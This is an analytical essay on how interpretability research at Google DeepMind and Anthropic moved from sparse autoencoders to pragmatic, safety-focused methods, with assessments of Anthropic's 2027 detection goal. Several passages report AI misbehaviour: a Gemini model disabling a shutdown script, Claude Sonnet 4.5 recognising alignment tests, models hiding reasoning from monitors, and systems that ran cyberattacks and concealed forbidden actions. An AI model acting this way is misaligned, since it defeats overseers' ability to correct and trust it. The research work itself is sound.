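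Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the SAE probes. It scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The score is the chance that a random harmful request gets a higher total than a random harmless one. No single SAE feature separated harmful from harmless requests well enough, even in the training examples. Probes using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

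Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar requests but by 0.04–0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE seemed to lose information that mattered most for unfamiliar requests.

SAEs did help the team find mistakes in its data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at telling the two groups apart, because only the harmless examples included questions. The team corrected such flaws before the main comparison, which made it slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns. But the team thought it could have found the flaws in other ways.

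Other researchers were getting similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple alternatives could match SAEs' apparent successes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda were co-authors, so this was not fully independent confirmation, but the researchers were probably not biased against the method. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and had been "initially tricked by promising results".

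Google DeepMind's team gave lower priority to research on improving SAEs but kept them as a tool. It suspected that the field had invested too much in them. Attempts to use SAEs to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour had disappointed, as had the harmful-intent results, which would not have been enough by themselves to justify the change.

Marks objected that the test was weak evidence about SAEs, because even a perfect SAE might not produce better detectors. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Nanda replied that labs care about detecting harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can detect it and SAEs can't. Both seem right, since someone could agree with Marks about what SAE features represent and still choose not to build a detector from them.

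In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They argue that SAEs may be poor at acting on concepts researchers already have in mind but are especially good at finding ones they haven't thought of. SAEs would then be useful at the start of an investigation, a much smaller role than providing a complete catalogue of a model's concepts.

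### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In September 2025, Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that the most ambitious version of the research Nanda once dreamed of was "probably dead". In December, Google DeepMind's team gave its full reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The team changed its agenda partly because it was disappointed with progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including its own. SAEs still rebuilt activations with significant errors, which showed no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which makes it hard to learn what the disabled part did. Models also increasingly used long chains of reasoning and outside tools, so researchers had far more to explain than a single pass through the network.

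The team also saw new opportunities because models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had previously only worried about, such as recognising tests and resisting shutdown. The team now starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then chooses a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first. It aims to check after about two weeks whether exploratory work has produced any results.

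In one of its examples, a Gemini model sometimes disabled a shutdown script so it could finish a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, without needing to examine its internals, and found that the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

In another example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them. A small team led by Jack Lindsey took the difference in activations between a pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, which made it less likely to treat the situation as a test. The rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind's team acknowledged that the subtraction might itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, but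 thought this unlikely. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

### How the team had stayed on its old path

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it made "significant tactical errors". It kept improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, but didn't know how that accuracy related to its goals. Nanda said in a talk that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

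This looks much like agenda lock-in, but without a public deadline. In the switching model, the team was probably overestimating *a*, the value of its existing agenda, because its measure of progress kept improving. The team also admits to a bias towards "fancy", intellectually satisfying techniques, and thinks that many researchers persist too long with unproductive work. In the talk, Nanda described the field as anchored on a few narrow ideas of how interpretability could help, such as understanding a model completely enough to be sure it contained no deception.

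Social pressure may also have played a role. A longtime sceptic who commented on Google DeepMind's post blamed the field's "genius worship culture" for keeping one approach dominant. The commenter also thanked Nanda for changing course openly, adding, "Most people pivot quietly." The team denied that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google and said it had a lot of autonomy.

Another commenter worried that the team was now giving up too easily, arguing that important discoveries often come from curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. The team partly agreed. Its members disagreed about how much basic science to do, but they wanted some of the field to continue with it. They also accepted that they were giving up on complete reverse-engineering "in a strictly technical sense", though they didn't think safety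 required it.

### Anthropic's update of December 2026

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had focused on a long-term agenda "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing how models think. Its practical work is mainly on the causes of unwanted behaviour and on misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

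Lindsey first describes the new demands on the team. Developers now monitor models largely by reading their answers and written reasoning, which will work less well if models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

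Anthropic also had incidents to investigate in which Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems or had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, or which details of the situation influenced it. Lindsey's team has recently put significant effort into these investigations.

Google DeepMind's team put more emphasis on its disappointment with the old agenda. The new demands are real, and several hardly existed in 2025, though a lab that had publicly promised a lot from interpretability might well prefer to talk about them. Lindsey does not mention the 2027 goal when introducing the shift, even though catching unspoken misbehaviour is close to what Amodei had wanted.

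### Newer ways to read a model's activations

Anthropic had also been developing methods that don't depend on a long list of SAE features. In May 2026 it introduced natural language autoencoders, for which it trained Claude to turn its own internal activity into readable text. Anthropic says that describing a model's workings in plain language makes it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning.

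Text explanations are much easier to read than thousands of numbered features, but harder to check. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of the field's new direction, points out that readers can't trace which part of the activity led to a given explanation. The model that writes the explanation may also describe thoughts that were never there. An explanation that describes a plan to deceive could therefore be a false alarm, and an innocent one could also be wrong.

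Another method, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a large body of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported an improved version in *Circuits Updates* in October. Some positions add mostly noise, so the new version groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group, and learns to ignore the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

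These methods could help Anthropic towards its 2027 goal without fully explaining any model. Because the goal doesn't specify a technique, the company was free to replace SAEs without revising its commitment. It also isn't clear which methods count as interpretability. A linear probe uses a model's activations, but Marks doesn't consider it interpretability if researchers only use it to classify examples. Anthropic could therefore come closer to its goal by using a broader definition.

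### Where the 2027 goal stands

The best evidence that interpretability is helping is probably the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which changing the model's activations revealed misbehaviour that behavioural tests had not found. Anthropic's recent system cards also include evidence from interpretability. This is progress since April 2025, when most of the evidence came from exercises and case studies.

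The evidence is still far from establishing a detection rate. The Sonnet result corrected a fault that researchers already suspected in one set of tests. In *AuditBench*, tools that examined models' internals had mixed results.

The auditing exercise that Amodei cited also looks weaker in retrospect. Anthropic had given the teams a representative sample of the model's training data, which included documents about the hidden flaw. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs on this task. Google DeepMind's team thought some of the successful solutions were little more than such a search, and doubted this would work on a model whose flaw nobody had planted.

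Meanwhile, the problem has become harder. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, the share of problems that researchers can detect with interpretability could fall even as the tools improve. Lindsey treats it as urgent to improve and evaluate tools that monitor activations, which suggests that Anthropic does not yet consider them good enough.

If "by 2027" means the end of 2026, Anthropic has almost certainly not shown that it met the goal. If it means the end of 2027, Anthropic could plausibly detect most problems of kinds it already knows how to look for by then, since AI agents now speed up much of this research. Showing that it can detect most naturally occurring problems would be much harder.

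### Why the announcements came a year apart

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Dated public goal | None | Reliably detect most model problems by 2027 |
| Early sign of change | Lower priority for SAE research, March 2025 | Practical work on auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 |
| Announcement | 1 December 2025 | 3 December 2026 |
| When priorities shifted, by the team's account | Over the previous year | Over the previous year |
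| Complete reverse-engineering | No longer the team's aim | No longer the main focus |

The public goal may have slowed Anthropic's change of agenda. Amodei had said publicly that the company was "doubling down", and a prompt announcement that its team was moving away from full understanding could have looked like a retreat. Little besides the timing supports this explanation. Google DeepMind's team published its negative results the month before Amodei's essay, so some of the evidence against SAEs was already public when he set the goal. This suggests that he gave that evidence less weight, or thought that other methods would work.

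Anthropic's goal was also practical. A team that had to detect most problems by 2027 would have had good reason to stop trying to explain every part of a model and work on detection instead, so the deadline should, if anything, have hastened the change. It might have discouraged Anthropic from abandoning interpretability for behavioural testing, but Google DeepMind's team had no deadline and didn't do that either.

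Anthropic may have had better reasons to persist with SAEs. According to Smith and colleagues, Anthropic researchers had found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse, where the relevant information was probably spread more widely through the prompt. Anthropic researchers had also used related methods to discover that models plan ahead, a finding that Google DeepMind's team counted among the field's successes. Marks, for one, had never thought that interpretability needed to be complete to be useful, so the failure to get a complete catalogue was less of a setback. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a different kind of simple probe generally matched SAEs where SAEs had seemed to have an advantage.

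Much of Anthropic's work may have changed well before Lindsey's post. Google DeepMind's team used the Sonnet audit as its main example of the new approach, so at least some people at Anthropic were already working this way in 2025. But Lindsey's team had only five members then. By December 2026, Lindsey was describing the priorities of Anthropic's whole interpretability team, so the practice seems to have begun in a small group and spread over the following year.

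The last explanation probably accounts for a good part of the gap, and honest disagreement about the evidence probably accounts for much of the rest. But both teams announced their changes after making them, so Anthropic's team as a whole probably did move later. Google DeepMind's team had no dated goal to defend and still stayed with SAEs for much of 2024, so a delay of several months at Anthropic needs no special explanation.

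The goal might have delayed Anthropic's announcement of the change more than the change itself. That would have harmed Anthropic little, but a student choosing a research topic in early 2026 could have learned from Google DeepMind that its team had left the old agenda without realising that Anthropic's team was leaving it too.

### If the labs left too early

In 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who previously worked at OpenAI, disputed the view that the old interpretability agenda was a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes that researchers can understand most neurons directly and that the belief in superposition came from misreading early evidence.

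The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that the model was packing unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts and did not seem to mix unrelated concepts to save space. For example, they had a single neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had a separate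 neuron for each kind.

He thinks that many of the apparently unrelated responses of a language model's neuron come from the neuron's gradual growth. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary study of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

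*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports a further result from Goodfire, which suggests that relatively few neurons matter at any given moment. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Testingthewaters cautions that nobody outside the labs knows whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished designs.

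According to *Media Monitor*, Potts thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata himself calls the idea a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what he counts as a single job. Even knowing what most neurons respond to would leave much to learn about how they combine to produce a decision. In a model with a million neurons, the unexplained 3% would be 30,000 neurons, and a rare, dangerous behaviour could depend on some of them.

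If Cammarata is right, though, both labs may have abandoned complete reverse-engineering for partly mistaken reasons. Superposition, which Google DeepMind's team listed among the main obstacles, would largely cease to be one, although others would remain, such as models' ability to compensate for disabled parts. The labs would still have been right to move away from SAEs, because SAEs use a second network to separate features that would have overlapped little in the first place.

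Work on reverse-engineering has continued without a public commitment to it, although a commitment might have helped keep researchers on it through a discouraging period. Goodfire is pursuing it, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with the company and that Altman is particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Google DeepMind's team has also said it could return to SAEs if someone makes real progress on their main flaws.
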